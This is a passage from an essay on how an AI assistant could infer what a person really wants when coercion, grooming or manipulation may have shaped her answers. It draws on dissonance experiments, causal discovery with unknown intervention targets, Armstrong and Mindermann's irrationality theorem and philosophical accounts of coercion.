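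But the relative can change these preferences too. After the grooming, Ana may say she is glad that he opened her eyes. Her statement is good evidence of how she sees the change now, but poor evidence of how she would have seen it before, so the grooming calculation applies again one step up the graph. Relying on her earlier view would bring back lock-in, since people sometimes come to value changes they would once have dreaded.

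Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between versions of a person. The AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Ana's assistant could probably move her savings to a better-paying account in her own name, but it couldn't make the transfer. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction.

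The rule also favours whatever happens by default, which sometimes helps the groomer. Suppose Ana set up a monthly payment to her relative while under his influence and now wants to stop it. The rule would keep the payments going, because the groomed Ana would object to stopping them.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should regulate how AI systems shape preferences over time instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. They want people to endorse the resulting changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. Ana's case shows why both conditions need more detail. Her reflection may itself be a product of the grooming, and someone still has to say which influences are manipulative.

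Their division of preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values is more immediately useful. Grooming may have changed Ana's wants without changing how much she values her independence. A conflict between the two would give the assistant a reason to delay the transfer, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had groomed her, because people's wants and values often conflict without outside influence.

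An assistant can at least keep separate estimates of what Ana wants now and what she wanted before, so that whoever chooses between them can see where they differ. If it kept only a single estimate of "Ana's preference", it would make that choice without anyone noticing.

### When saying leads to wanting

Ana's graph still assumes that saying "yes" doesn't make her want the transfer. Social psychologists have challenged that assumption since the 1950s. If they are right, the threat that made her say "yes" may also have changed what she wants.

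The classic experiment is reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959). Male students at Stanford spent an hour on dull tasks, first loading and emptying a tray of spools and then turning pegs. The experimenter offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group told nobody anything. An interviewer who didn't know the students' groups then asked each one what he really thought of the tasks, supposedly for a separate survey by the psychology department.

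Festinger and Carlsmith predicted that the smaller payment would change opinions more. Saying something one doesn't believe causes discomfort, which they called dissonance, and a large payment reduces it by giving the speaker a good reason for having said it. A student paid only $1 could reduce the discomfort by deciding the tasks had been fun.

On a scale from −5 to +5, the control group rated the tasks at −0.45, the $20 group at −0.05 and the $1 group at +1.35. The $1 group differed significantly from both others. The students also rated how much they wanted to take part in a similar experiment, which is closer to a preference in the sense used for Ana. The averages followed the same pattern, at −0.62 for the control group, −0.25 for $20 and +1.20 for $1, but these differences were not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

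The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 of the original 71. Most of the 11 had become suspicious, refused the job or told the woman the truth. Seven came from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Students who disliked the tasks most may have been the most likely to refuse or tell the truth, so discarding them could have raised the averages, especially in the $1 group.

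Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a much larger test, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment that varied how free people felt to refuse, so it doesn't directly compare payments of $1 and $20. Students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their own university, usually a rise in tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they could decline and told another to begin. A third group could also decline, but wrote about other policies. Dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will change most among students who felt free to decline, because they can't blame the instructions for what they wrote.

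| Group | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change from an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded they could decline | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to begin | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Writing in favour of the policy increased support by about half a point more than writing about something else. The reminder made no detectable difference, although students who received it reported feeling freer to refuse.

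Critics questioned whether the group meant to feel unfree felt unfree enough for a fair test, since it rated its own freedom at 4.44 out of 9 on average. Pauer, Linner and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that students with strong views may both feel less free and change less, which would produce this pattern without any dissonance. They also pointed to nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their "unfree" groups felt even freer. They accepted that one failed replication doesn't refute dissonance theory as a whole.

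The replication therefore supports an arrow from what people say to what they want, but not the claim that this arrow is stronger when people feel free. Dissonance may not cause the effect. Students who wrote in favour of the policy reported more discomfort, but the most uncomfortable among them supported it least. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. If so, a relative who made Ana write out reasons for the transfer would probably change her mind more than one who only made her say "yes".

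The assistant can include this effect in the graph without a loop by giving each variable a date. Ana's preference on Monday helps cause her statement that day, which helps cause her preference on Tuesday. A threat on Monday affects her statement and, through it, can affect her later preferences. Her "yes" on Monday is weak evidence of what she wanted that day. If she freely repeats it on Tuesday, that is good evidence of what she wants on Tuesday and slightly weaker evidence of what she wanted before the threat.

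A single statement probably has a small effect. Even after arguing for the policy, the students remained firmly opposed on average. But Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the students had spent at most five minutes writing an essay, so their result doesn't show how long the change lasts or what months of repetition would do. The effect may also be larger for someone who is undecided. Reviewing research on choices, Kanwal and Tran report that choosing an option changes preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. They add that asking people what they want can itself shape the answer. If Ana had never thought about the transfer, the assistant's question could therefore help create the preference it was meant to discover.

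## Whether data can reveal the entry point

So far the assistant has known which factor of the graph the relative's influence changed. If it doesn't know, it can't find out from statements alone, however many it collects.

### Two stories for the same answers

Suppose the assistant serves many people in Ana's position, each with a relative who wants control of their savings. At first nobody faces a threat, 30 percent want the transfer, and 32 percent say "yes". A year later, 70 percent say "yes".

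One explanation is that more people now want the transfer. If everyone is still free to refuse, the share *p* who want it must satisfy

0.953*p* + 0.047(1 − *p*) = 0.70

which gives *p* = 0.72. The other explanation is that preferences stayed where they were and relatives began making threats. In the threat model with T = 6, 96.7 percent of threatened people say "yes" even though only 30 percent of them want the transfer. The share *t* under threat must then satisfy

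0.319(1 − *t*) + 0.967*t* = 0.70

which gives *t* = 0.59. Both stories fit exactly, and so do many mixtures of them. For example, half of the people could want the transfer while 42 percent face a threat.

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, enough data would determine its value. The share of people who want the transfer is not identifiable here, because a million more answers would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but would not help us choose between the stories.

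The choice between the two stories matters a great deal for each person. If a speaker says "yes", the chance that they want the transfer is 98 percent in the first story and 42 percent in the second. An assistant that initially considers the two stories equally likely will put the chance at 70 percent, and will still do so after a million answers.

### Adding a private behaviour

The assistant can make progress if it also observes something that depends on preferences but not on threats. Suppose its app has a page that explains how to share an account, and relatives can't see who opens it. Eighty percent of the people who want the transfer open the page, as do 20 percent of those who don't.

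| | At first | Later, if preferences changed | Later, if threats spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the transfer | 30% | 72% | 30% |
| Face a threat | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Say "yes" | 32% | 70% | 70% |
| Open the page | 38% | 63% | 38% |
| Open the page, among those who say "yes" | 74% | 79% | 45% |

The stories now make different predictions, and it doesn't take many people to tell them apart. The page visits of 20 people would typically favour the true story by about 14 to 1. The assistant can also recognise a mixture, because the share who want the transfer is

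(share who open the page − 0.20) / 0.60

If half of the people open the page, half of them want the transfer, and threats must account for the remaining "yes" answers.

All of this assumes that the threats don't affect who opens the page. But if relatives do check, frightened people might open it to look cooperative. If about 81 percent of threatened people opened the page regardless of what they wanted, the overall share of visitors would rise to 63 percent without any change in preferences. Looking at both indicators together would hardly help, because 80 percent of people who say "yes" would open the page, compared with 79 percent if preferences had really changed. The assistant would need records of several thousand people to detect that difference.

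The page also can't distinguish every pair of entry points, because people who believe the false story about the failing bank would open the page too. To tell whether people were misled by a lie or changed what they value for its own sake, the assistant would need a different indicator, such as what they do after they learn the truth about the bank.

The assistant could measure the 80 and 20 percent figures directly only in people whose preferences it already knew. Two yes-or-no indicators provide three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns (the share who want the transfer and two rates for each indicator). Three indicators provide seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is generally enough if each indicator depends on preference and the indicators are otherwise unrelated. Even then, the data would divide people into two groups without showing which group wants the transfer.

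### Finding the entry point when every variable is on record

Researchers who study how to learn causal graphs from data call an entry point an "intervention target". Many of them have genetics in mind, where experimenters don't always know what they changed because gene-editing tools can cut DNA at unintended sites.

Their methods compare data sets to find which factors of the graph changed, and here the changed factor is the entry point. Suppose the assistant could read everyone's preferences. If preferences had changed, it would see the share of people who want the transfer rise from 30 to 72 percent, while willing people still said "yes" 95 percent of the time and unwilling people 5 percent. If threats had spread, the share would stay at 30 percent, but willing people would say "yes" 98 percent of the time and unwilling people 58 percent.

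*Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) turns this comparison into a general rule. The learner has one data set collected without interventions and others collected under unknown ones. It compares each variable's distribution across two data sets, first on its own and then given every possible combination of the other variables. A variable counts as a target only if its distribution differs in all of these comparisons. When threats spread, the preference variable doesn't count as a target because its overall distribution stays the same. The statement variable does, because its distribution changes both overall and given people's preferences.

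The rule finds every target if intervening on a variable makes a difference in all of those comparisons, an assumption called direct faithfulness. Squires and colleagues show that, under this assumption, a learner that doesn't know the targets can narrow down the causal graph just as far as one that does. It may still be left with several graphs, since different graphs can produce the same data.

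They also show how the assumption can fail. Suppose a first variable has variance 1, and a second equals the first plus independent noise of variance 1, so the second has variance 2. An intervention on the second variable halves the effect of the first and raises the noise variance to 1.75, so the second variable's total variance is still 0.25 + 1.75 = 2. A model with the arrow reversed and the intervention on the *first* variable produces exactly the same data.

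A badly worded question could similarly loosen the link between preference and answer in Ana's group without changing the share who say "yes". The assistant could still locate the change if it knew that preferences cause statements rather than the reverse. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but the essay-writing experiments give some reason to doubt it when people have had time to talk themselves into a view.

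Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, search for the graph and the targets together. Their method uses neural networks to represent each variable's probability rule, and gives every candidate explanation a score:

score = fit to the data − λ × (number of arrows) − λ_R × (number of targets)

Here λ and λ_R are small positive penalties, and the number of targets is summed over all the data sets. The paper's second theorem shows that, when the targets are unknown, the best-scoring explanation has exactly the right targets and a graph that the data can't distinguish from the true one. Roughly, leaving out a real target worsens the fit, and adding a spurious one adds to the penalty without improving the fit.

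The theorem assumes unlimited data, networks flexible enough to represent the true distributions, and a version of faithfulness. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded ones. In simulations with 10 or 20 variables and 10,000 samples, the method generally recovered graphs more accurately than the algorithm of Squires and colleagues, except when the relationships were linear and the graphs had few arrows.

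The score is useful for comparing the two stories, even though the theorem doesn't apply to them because preferences are hidden. Both stories fit the answers perfectly and change a single factor, so they score the same. The penalty would count against the mixture, which changes two factors, even though the mixture might be what happened. Preferring few changes makes sense when influences are rare and separate, but it makes less sense in Ana's case, because her relative may threaten and flatter her in the same week.

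Searching over all combinations of variables soon becomes slow. *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models* (Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of that work by assuming that every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. In this model, an intervention changes the variance of a variable's noise and may also change the weights.

Their algorithm compares the inverse covariance matrices of the two data sets. The diagonal entry for a variable differs between them only if the variable is a target or directly causes one, so the algorithm can immediately discard variables whose entries don't differ. For each remaining variable, it looks for a group of variables within which that variable's entry doesn't change, and if it finds one, it rules the variable out as a target. In tests with 100 variables and 5,000 samples, 94 percent of the variables it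 named were real targets, and it found 98 percent of the real targets. It took 0.3 seconds, while the algorithm of Squires and colleagues took about a minute for similar accuracy.

Varıcı and colleagues say that their fast method applies only to linear models, whereas the logistic function in Ana's model is curved. Their definition of a target also excludes influences that weaken the effect of people's preferences on their answers without adding noise, as some kinds of pressure may do.

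### Why the learner needs a baseline

An earlier result seems to contradict the claim that knowing the targets adds nothing. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (He and Geng, 2016) gives an example in which one of two variables causes the other. An experimenter makes a hard intervention on the first variable, and the two remain correlated. If the learner knows the target, it can conclude that the first variable causes the second, because the intervention would have cut any arrow in the opposite direction. If it doesn't, the same correlation could come from an intervention on the second variable in a graph where the second causes the first, so the learner can't determine the direction.

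The difference appears to arise because He and Geng use only data collected under the intervention, while Squires and colleagues assume throughout that the learner also has data collected without one. With such a baseline, the learner in the example could see which factor had changed. If the first variable is both the cause and the target, its own distribution changes, but the distribution of the second given the first doesn't. The reversed explanation predicts the opposite pattern, so the learner can rule it out except in special cases.

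Brouillard and colleagues point out that their theorem, too, implicitly assumes the learner knows which data set is the baseline. This is a substantial assumption about people. Comparing two data sets can show that people's way of answering changed, but not which set is the baseline. An assistant that took the answers given later, under threat, as its baseline would correctly conclude that the influence acts on statements, but would wrongly infer that people had originally been under pressure to say "no".

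More data sets help somewhat. Suppose the assistant has records from a free group, a threatened group and a groomed group, and can again read everyone's preferences. If the free group is the baseline, two factors changed, one for each other group. If either of the others is the baseline, three factors changed. Choosing the baseline with the fewest changes would therefore select the free group. But this method selects the group that has most in common with the others, and if everyone in the society faces some background pressure, that group won't be free either.

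He and Geng show that a learner can recover part of a causal graph without any baseline. If each variable is free of intervention in at least one data set, and the learner makes no statistical errors, it can identify which variables are directly linked. It can also find every place where two variables that are not directly linked both cause a third, which fixes the direction of those links. A graph with only a preference and a statement has no such place, so the method would not determine the direction of its single link.

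### When preferences are hidden

The assistant can't observe anyone's preferences directly, so it has to infer both the preferences and the influences that changed them from other evidence. Two papers from 2023 study the general form of this problem. In both, hidden variables produce the measurements through an unknown function, and the learner has to infer the variables from the measurements.

*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) obtains the more encouraging result. The learner isn't given the number of hidden variables, the graph connecting them, or the target of each intervention. With unlimited data, and under assumptions described below, it can recover all three, except for the names of the variables. For instance, it can determine that two interventions act on the same hidden variable, and that this variable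 causes another one.

But the learner can't fully recover the values of the hidden variables. If one hidden variable causes a second, adding some of the first to the second always gives another valid explanation. Suppose the two variables are how much people want the transfer and how ready they are to agree to it aloud. The learner might find the right graph and entry points but still learn a version of "readiness" that has some of the preference mixed in.

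An example in the same paper shows how badly things can go when the assumptions fail. In Ana's terms, let *W* be how much a person wants the transfer, with variance 1, and let readiness *R* equal *W* plus independent noise of variance 1. Grooming adds 1 to *W*, and a threat adds 1 to *R*. The same people can also be described using *R* and *C* = *R* − *W*, which we could call compliance. *C* also has variance 1, and *R* equals *C* plus independent noise of variance 1, where the noise is now *W*. This description has the same form as the first, but its root cause is compliance instead of preference.

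But the entry points are swapped in the new description. Grooming raises *W* and *R* equally and leaves *C* unchanged, so it now acts on readiness. A threat raises *C*, so it acts on the root cause. A learner that identified the root cause as the person's preference would wrongly infer that threats change what people want while grooming changes only what they are ready to say, and no amount of data of this kind would correct the error.

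Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a linear combination of variables can't cancel an intervention's effects in this way. The assumption often holds when the causal relationships are nonlinear. Whether it holds for preferences and statements is an empirical question.

Their other requirements are also demanding. The unknown function must be a polynomial of a kind that lets the learner recover the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, which requires at least as many measurements as hidden variables. A single yes-or-no answer can't reveal both a preference and a level of fear, which is why extra answers did nothing to separate the two stories. Every hidden variable must also be the target of at least one intervention, and each intervention must have only one target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too optimistic, since drugs often affect several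 variables at once. Relatives who threaten and lie also affect more than one variable.

The method was tested on genetic data from 8,907 untreated cells and 99,590 cells in which experimenters had activated one or two of 105 genes. The model was trained only on the untreated cells and those with one activated gene. It predicted average gene activity in cells with two activated genes quite well, though for some pairs it generated the wrong types of cell. Some of the causal links it found agreed with earlier biological work. These results are good evidence that the approach can predict the effects of new combinations of influences, but weaker evidence that it found the right hidden variables, because nobody could check those directly.

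*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) assumes more about the graph and less about the function. The connections between the hidden variables are known, but the function that turns them into measurements can be any smooth, reversible one. Given known targets, a baseline, and one suitable intervention on each hidden variable, a learner can separate each variable from everything except that variable's own causes. Variables with no causes in the graph are therefore fully separated, as are all variables if the interventions are hard.

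That would help the assistant, because preference has no causes in Ana's simplest graph. But the assistant needs to know what the influences targeted, and at least one must be known to have changed preferences. Liang and colleagues report "fundamental and strong limits to identifiability" when the targets are completely unknown, even though the learner has the correct graph.

This doesn't contradict the result of Zhang and colleagues, who restrict the function to polynomials, allow only one target per intervention, and rule out cancelling effects. Those restrictions probably replace much of the information that Liang and colleagues get from knowing the targets. If a learner has neither, we can't expect more data to reveal the entry point.

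Partial knowledge can be enough in special cases. If the hidden variables don't affect each other and the learner knows that each data set has a different target, it can recover the variables without knowing which target belongs to which data set. However, it won't know which recovered variable is which.

### One person and one statement

These theorems concern whole distributions, but the assistant may have only a single "yes" from Ana, in which case it can't compare her distribution of answers with and without a threat. It can still learn from other people how threats, lies and grooming usually show up in answers, and use the results as prior probabilities for Ana. How much her "yes" reveals then depends on how relevant that group is to her. Her answer can't settle which of two explanations is right if the group's data couldn't distinguish them.

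Asking Ana repeatedly gives the assistant several data sets about the same person. Suppose she says "yes" five times at home, where her relative lives, and "no" five times at work. She may never want the transfer but be under threat at home. Or she may never be under threat, and want the transfer when she is at home but not when she is at work. In the model with T = 6, both explanations give her ten answers the same probability, about 62 percent.

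Most people would reasonably choose the first explanation, because preferences about one's life savings don't usually change twice a day. The ten answers can't test this assumption about how quickly preferences change, and it becomes less reliable over longer periods. If the "no" answers came from last year and the "yes" answers from this one, grooming, a genuine reconciliation and a new threat would all be plausible explanations.

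Ana's private behaviour helps in the same way as the group's did, though a single observation is weak evidence. After saying "yes", she is 1.7 times as likely to open the page about sharing an account if preferences in her group changed as she is if threats spread. Even if the assistant already knows that threats spread, a visit to the page raises the probability that she wants the transfer from 0.42 to 0.74, and not visiting lowers it to 0.15.

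### What ordinary preference data contain

Developers train language models partly on preference data, which people create by comparing two responses and choosing the better one. A typical record contains the question, the two responses and the choice. It usually does not show how the person behaves in private, what pressure they were under, or which choices to treat as a baseline.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) compares common ways of collecting these data with the assumptions that causal inference needs. One problem it identifies is user-specific confounding, in which something about the person affects both their situation and their choice.

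Confounding could easily arise among people like Ana if they choose their own questions. Suppose 60 percent of those who ask about transfers to relatives do so under threat, compared with 5 percent of all users, and that 30 percent of each group want such a transfer. Of the people who ask, 71 percent would approve of the transfer, compared with 35 percent if the developer asked users at random. A learner trained on the people who ask would greatly overestimate how much people in general like these transfers.

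Assigning questions at random removes that bias, but the 5 percent who still face a threat remain under pressure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions in data collection because passively observed data have inherent limits. For locating the entry point, the most useful interventions would vary either the pressure or the preferences while holding the other fixed.

### Finding a preference inside a trained network

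In the causal graphs so far, someone chose to include a variable called "preference". A neural network trained to predict what people say has many internal quantities, but none are labelled. Even if one of them tracks what people want, somebody still has to identify which one it is.

The network may also have no such quantity. In the logistic model, Ana's answer depends only on the sum of her preference's pull (3 or −3) and the penalty for refusing. If she wants the transfer and faces no threat, the sum is 3. If she doesn't want it and faces a threat with T = 6, the sum is −3 + 6 = 3. A network that predicts only her answer can do so as well as possible by storing only this sum, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

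Training the network to predict page visits as well would push it to distinguish the willing Ana, who opens the page 80 percent of the time, from the frightened one, who opens it 20 percent of the time. The Bayesian in the 2014 thread hoped that better prediction would bring correct inferences, which is plausible if the model has to predict things that preferences affect and pressure doesn't. If the same pressure can affect everything the model predicts, it can predict perfectly without ever distinguishing preferences from pressure.

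Even if a network separates them, a researcher still has to work out which is which. Zhang and colleagues recover hidden variables without identifying what each one represents, and Liang and colleagues show that each variable's scale is also arbitrary, including its direction. So a researcher might isolate a quantity that represents Ana's preference exactly and still not know whether a high value means she wants the transfer or doesn't.

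If we label the quantities by looking for the one that best predicts what people say they want, we would tend to find the sum where threats are common, because the sum determines what people say. A better test would use cases in which preference and statement are known to differ, such as people who agreed under threat and took it back once they were safe. A fairly small number of such cases might be enough to identify the right quantity, but someone has to establish independently that those people were under pressure when they agreed and free when they took it back.

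## What counts as pressure rather than a reason

To find people who agreed under pressure, someone must first decide what counts as pressure, and more observation won't settle that. Even if the assistant knew everything Ana would say or do in every possible situation, with or without her relative in the room, it would still have to decide which of her answers to discount.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

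Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, contains all of the person's skill, habits and errors, and turns a reward function into a policy, π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with someone's behaviour if p(R) = π.

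The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, including one that rewards her for losing all her money.

Three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, fit anyone's behaviour:

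- Ana wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π regardless.
- Ana wants exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever action π selects and 0 to every other action, and her planner picks the highest score.
- Ana wants the opposite of what she does. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever action π selects and 0 to every other action, and her planner picks the lowest score.

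An assistant that adopted the second pair would take every coerced "yes" as sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how bad a mistake could be, measured by regret, which is the reward a person loses compared with the best available outcome. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with Ana's behaviour makes the regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

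In the logistic model, an unwilling Ana says "yes" 95 percent of the time under the threat and 5 percent of the time without it. A rival account with no penalty again predicts exactly the same answers. In that account, Ana wants whatever her relative asks for when he uses a threatening tone, and otherwise wants to keep her savings, in both cases with the usual strength of 3.

Watching whether Ana opens the page about sharing accounts wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because someone defending the rival explanation can add that she also wants to ignore the page when her relative threatens her. If she later calls the police, they can add that she wanted to do that as well. Nobody would believe this explanation, but people reject it because of what they already think about fear and money, not because her behaviour contradicts it.

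Methods that infer preferences from behaviour get around the theorem by assuming a planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model. The logistic model of Ana's answers is one example. Assumptions about the reward function can further narrow the possible rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a learner can determine rewards exactly if it knows some policy with an expected reward of zero in every situation.

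Even with the right planner, a learner may not be able to infer enough about what a person values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose impatience doesn't follow the standard exponential formula, such as those who care much more about today than tomorrow but hardly distinguish one distant day from the next. A learner can't infer enough about their rewards from their behaviour to work out which policy would be best for them.

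### Why simplicity doesn't help

If the assistant preferred the simplest explanation because the rival account of Ana seems contrived, it might choose a degenerate pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. The degenerate pairs add almost nothing to π, so they are among the simplest.

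A sensible account of Ana must also include how strongly fear affects her answers and when she is merely confused. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify how large this effect is and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that π alone doesn't settle such details, so a sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

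The conjecture is open to doubt. If Ana's brain works out her actions from something like preferences, the shortest description of her behaviour may refer to those preferences, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements refers to gravity instead of listing their positions. The sensible pair would then also be among the simplest.

But simplicity would still not select it. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If a sensible pair fits Ana's behaviour, so does a pair in which she wants the exact opposite and always plans against herself, and the second pair needs only two extra minus signs. A strict preference for short programs might still favour one of them, since a program ten bits shorter can get about 1,000 times the weight. But differences that small depend on the programming language, and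 some languages would favour the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that taking the program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

The way Ana reaches her decisions could provide evidence about her values that is missing from her behaviour. In another example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand. If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need to know what each part of the program represents, and finding a preference inside a trained network is difficult for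 the same reason.

### A definition of overriding someone's preferences

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper defines manipulation using planners and reward functions. An action "overrides" a person's reward function R if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret for R.

In the appendix, an AI can leave a person alone or make them act as if they had a different reward function, which the AI chooses. Ana's relative can play the AI's part. Suppose she keeps her savings if he leaves her alone and gives them to him if he grooms her, and that she scores 1 for getting what she wants and 0 otherwise. Three accounts predict what she does:

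| How Ana plans | What Ana wants | Regret after grooming | Did he override her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally, whether groomed or not | To keep her savings, unless groomed, and then to give them away | 0 | No |
| Rationally, unless groomed, and then as he directs | To keep her savings, unless groomed, and then to give them away | 0 | No |
| Rationally, unless groomed, and then as he directs | To keep her savings either way | 1 | Yes |

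The definition begins "Given a compatible (p, R)", so someone has to choose a row before applying it. Most people would choose the third based on their own view of grooming, but the definition was supposed to provide that view. Once they have chosen a row, the definition is useful for measuring how badly an influence serves the person.

The definition also has no natural zero point. If an AI could make Ana perfectly rational and didn't, that would count as an override too, because she would do worse by her own reward function than she could have. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as "mental integrity" and "self-determination".

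### Threats, offers and baselines

The missing assumption might come from philosophy, since philosophers have tried to say what separates pressure from an ordinary reason. Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, Nozick held that one person coerces another when he credibly says he will make some action less desirable for her than not doing it, and she refrains from the action partly to avoid that consequence.

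Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because they have the same form, "I will do this if and only if you do that". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The logistic model also treats threats and offers alike. Nozick proposed that a threat, unlike an offer, would leave the person worse off than a baseline.

One possible baseline is what would normally have happened. Nozick's own counterexample is a slave owner who beats a man every day and proposes to spare him tomorrow if he does some task. Compared with a normal day, this is an offer, yet the man clearly acts under a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that this baseline can also make an offer look like a threat. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were, but has only made them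 a poorer offer.

A moral baseline, meaning how the person ought to fare, gives a better answer in both cases. Alan Wertheimer's version requires that the proposal threaten to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and that they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This works less well when a threat is legitimate. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Defenders of non-moral accounts say that the officer coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces a victim.

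A learner inferring what someone wants should discount legitimate threats as well as illegitimate ones. A man who drops his gun in front of an armed officer has revealed almost nothing about whether he wanted to keep it. To infer his preference, the learner needs to know whether he would have dropped it without the threat, and that doesn't depend on whether the threat was legitimate. A learner that discounted only illegitimate threats would wrongly conclude that people who pay parking fines want to pay them.

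Legitimacy matters when the assistant decides whether to act on a choice. Suppose Ana's relative has paid her rent for years, though he doesn't owe it to her, and now says he will stop unless she makes the transfer. This is a threat if the baseline is the normal course of events, in which he keeps paying, but probably an offer if the baseline is what he morally owes her. Either way, her "yes" is weak evidence that she would want the transfer if the rent were safe. But the assistant should carry out the transfer if this is a fair bargain, which she is entitled to accept, and has a reason to hold back if it is coercion.

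When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. Ana would rather have her rent paid, so the relative is threatening her. This is circular for a learner, which needs to know her preferences to decide which of her statements about them to trust. This is sometimes harmless, since the assistant can be confident that Ana wants her rent paid without knowing what she thinks of the transfer. But the recipient's preferences can't settle every case. Michael Gorr proposed using them even when the baselines agree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that workers would prefer to receive their wages without working. Gorr's rule would make it coercive to warn an idle employee that he might lose his job.

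In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that most philosophers since Nozick have focused on how threats put pressure on the victim's will. According to Kiener's summary, Anderson instead sees coercion as using a large difference in power to limit what someone can do. An assistant might be able to observe some of this without knowing what Ana wants, for example by checking who holds her lease and who has her bank card. Someone would still have to tell it how large the difference in power must be.

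### Accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define because it covers influences that work in very different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, each of which handles some cases badly.

| Manipulation is influence that... | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
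| Bypasses reason | Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine | A teenager openly nagging for a new phone |
| Tricks someone into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind | Iago convincing Othello that his wife is unfaithful | Peer pressure that involves no falsehood |
| Applies pressure short of coercion | Emotional blackmail | Misdirection that makes refusing no harder |

Loosening the first account makes it too broad. If every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then so do graphic warnings about smoking. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential, but argues that it too fails.

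Trickery usually affects what Ana believes, while nagging may change only what she says, so they call for different inferences. A learner that combined the accounts and discounted any influence that fit one of them would miss this difference. If the assistant were told only that her relative "manipulated" her, it couldn't determine which inference to make.

Robert Noggle argued in 2025 that manipulation always works by causing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's definition and has the same limitation, since deciding that Ana made a mistake requires some standard for what she should have chosen. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and listed features that make an influence more or less manipulative, such as exploiting a person's vulnerabilities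 or concealing what is happening. A learner can work with degrees of manipulation, but someone has to decide how much each feature counts.

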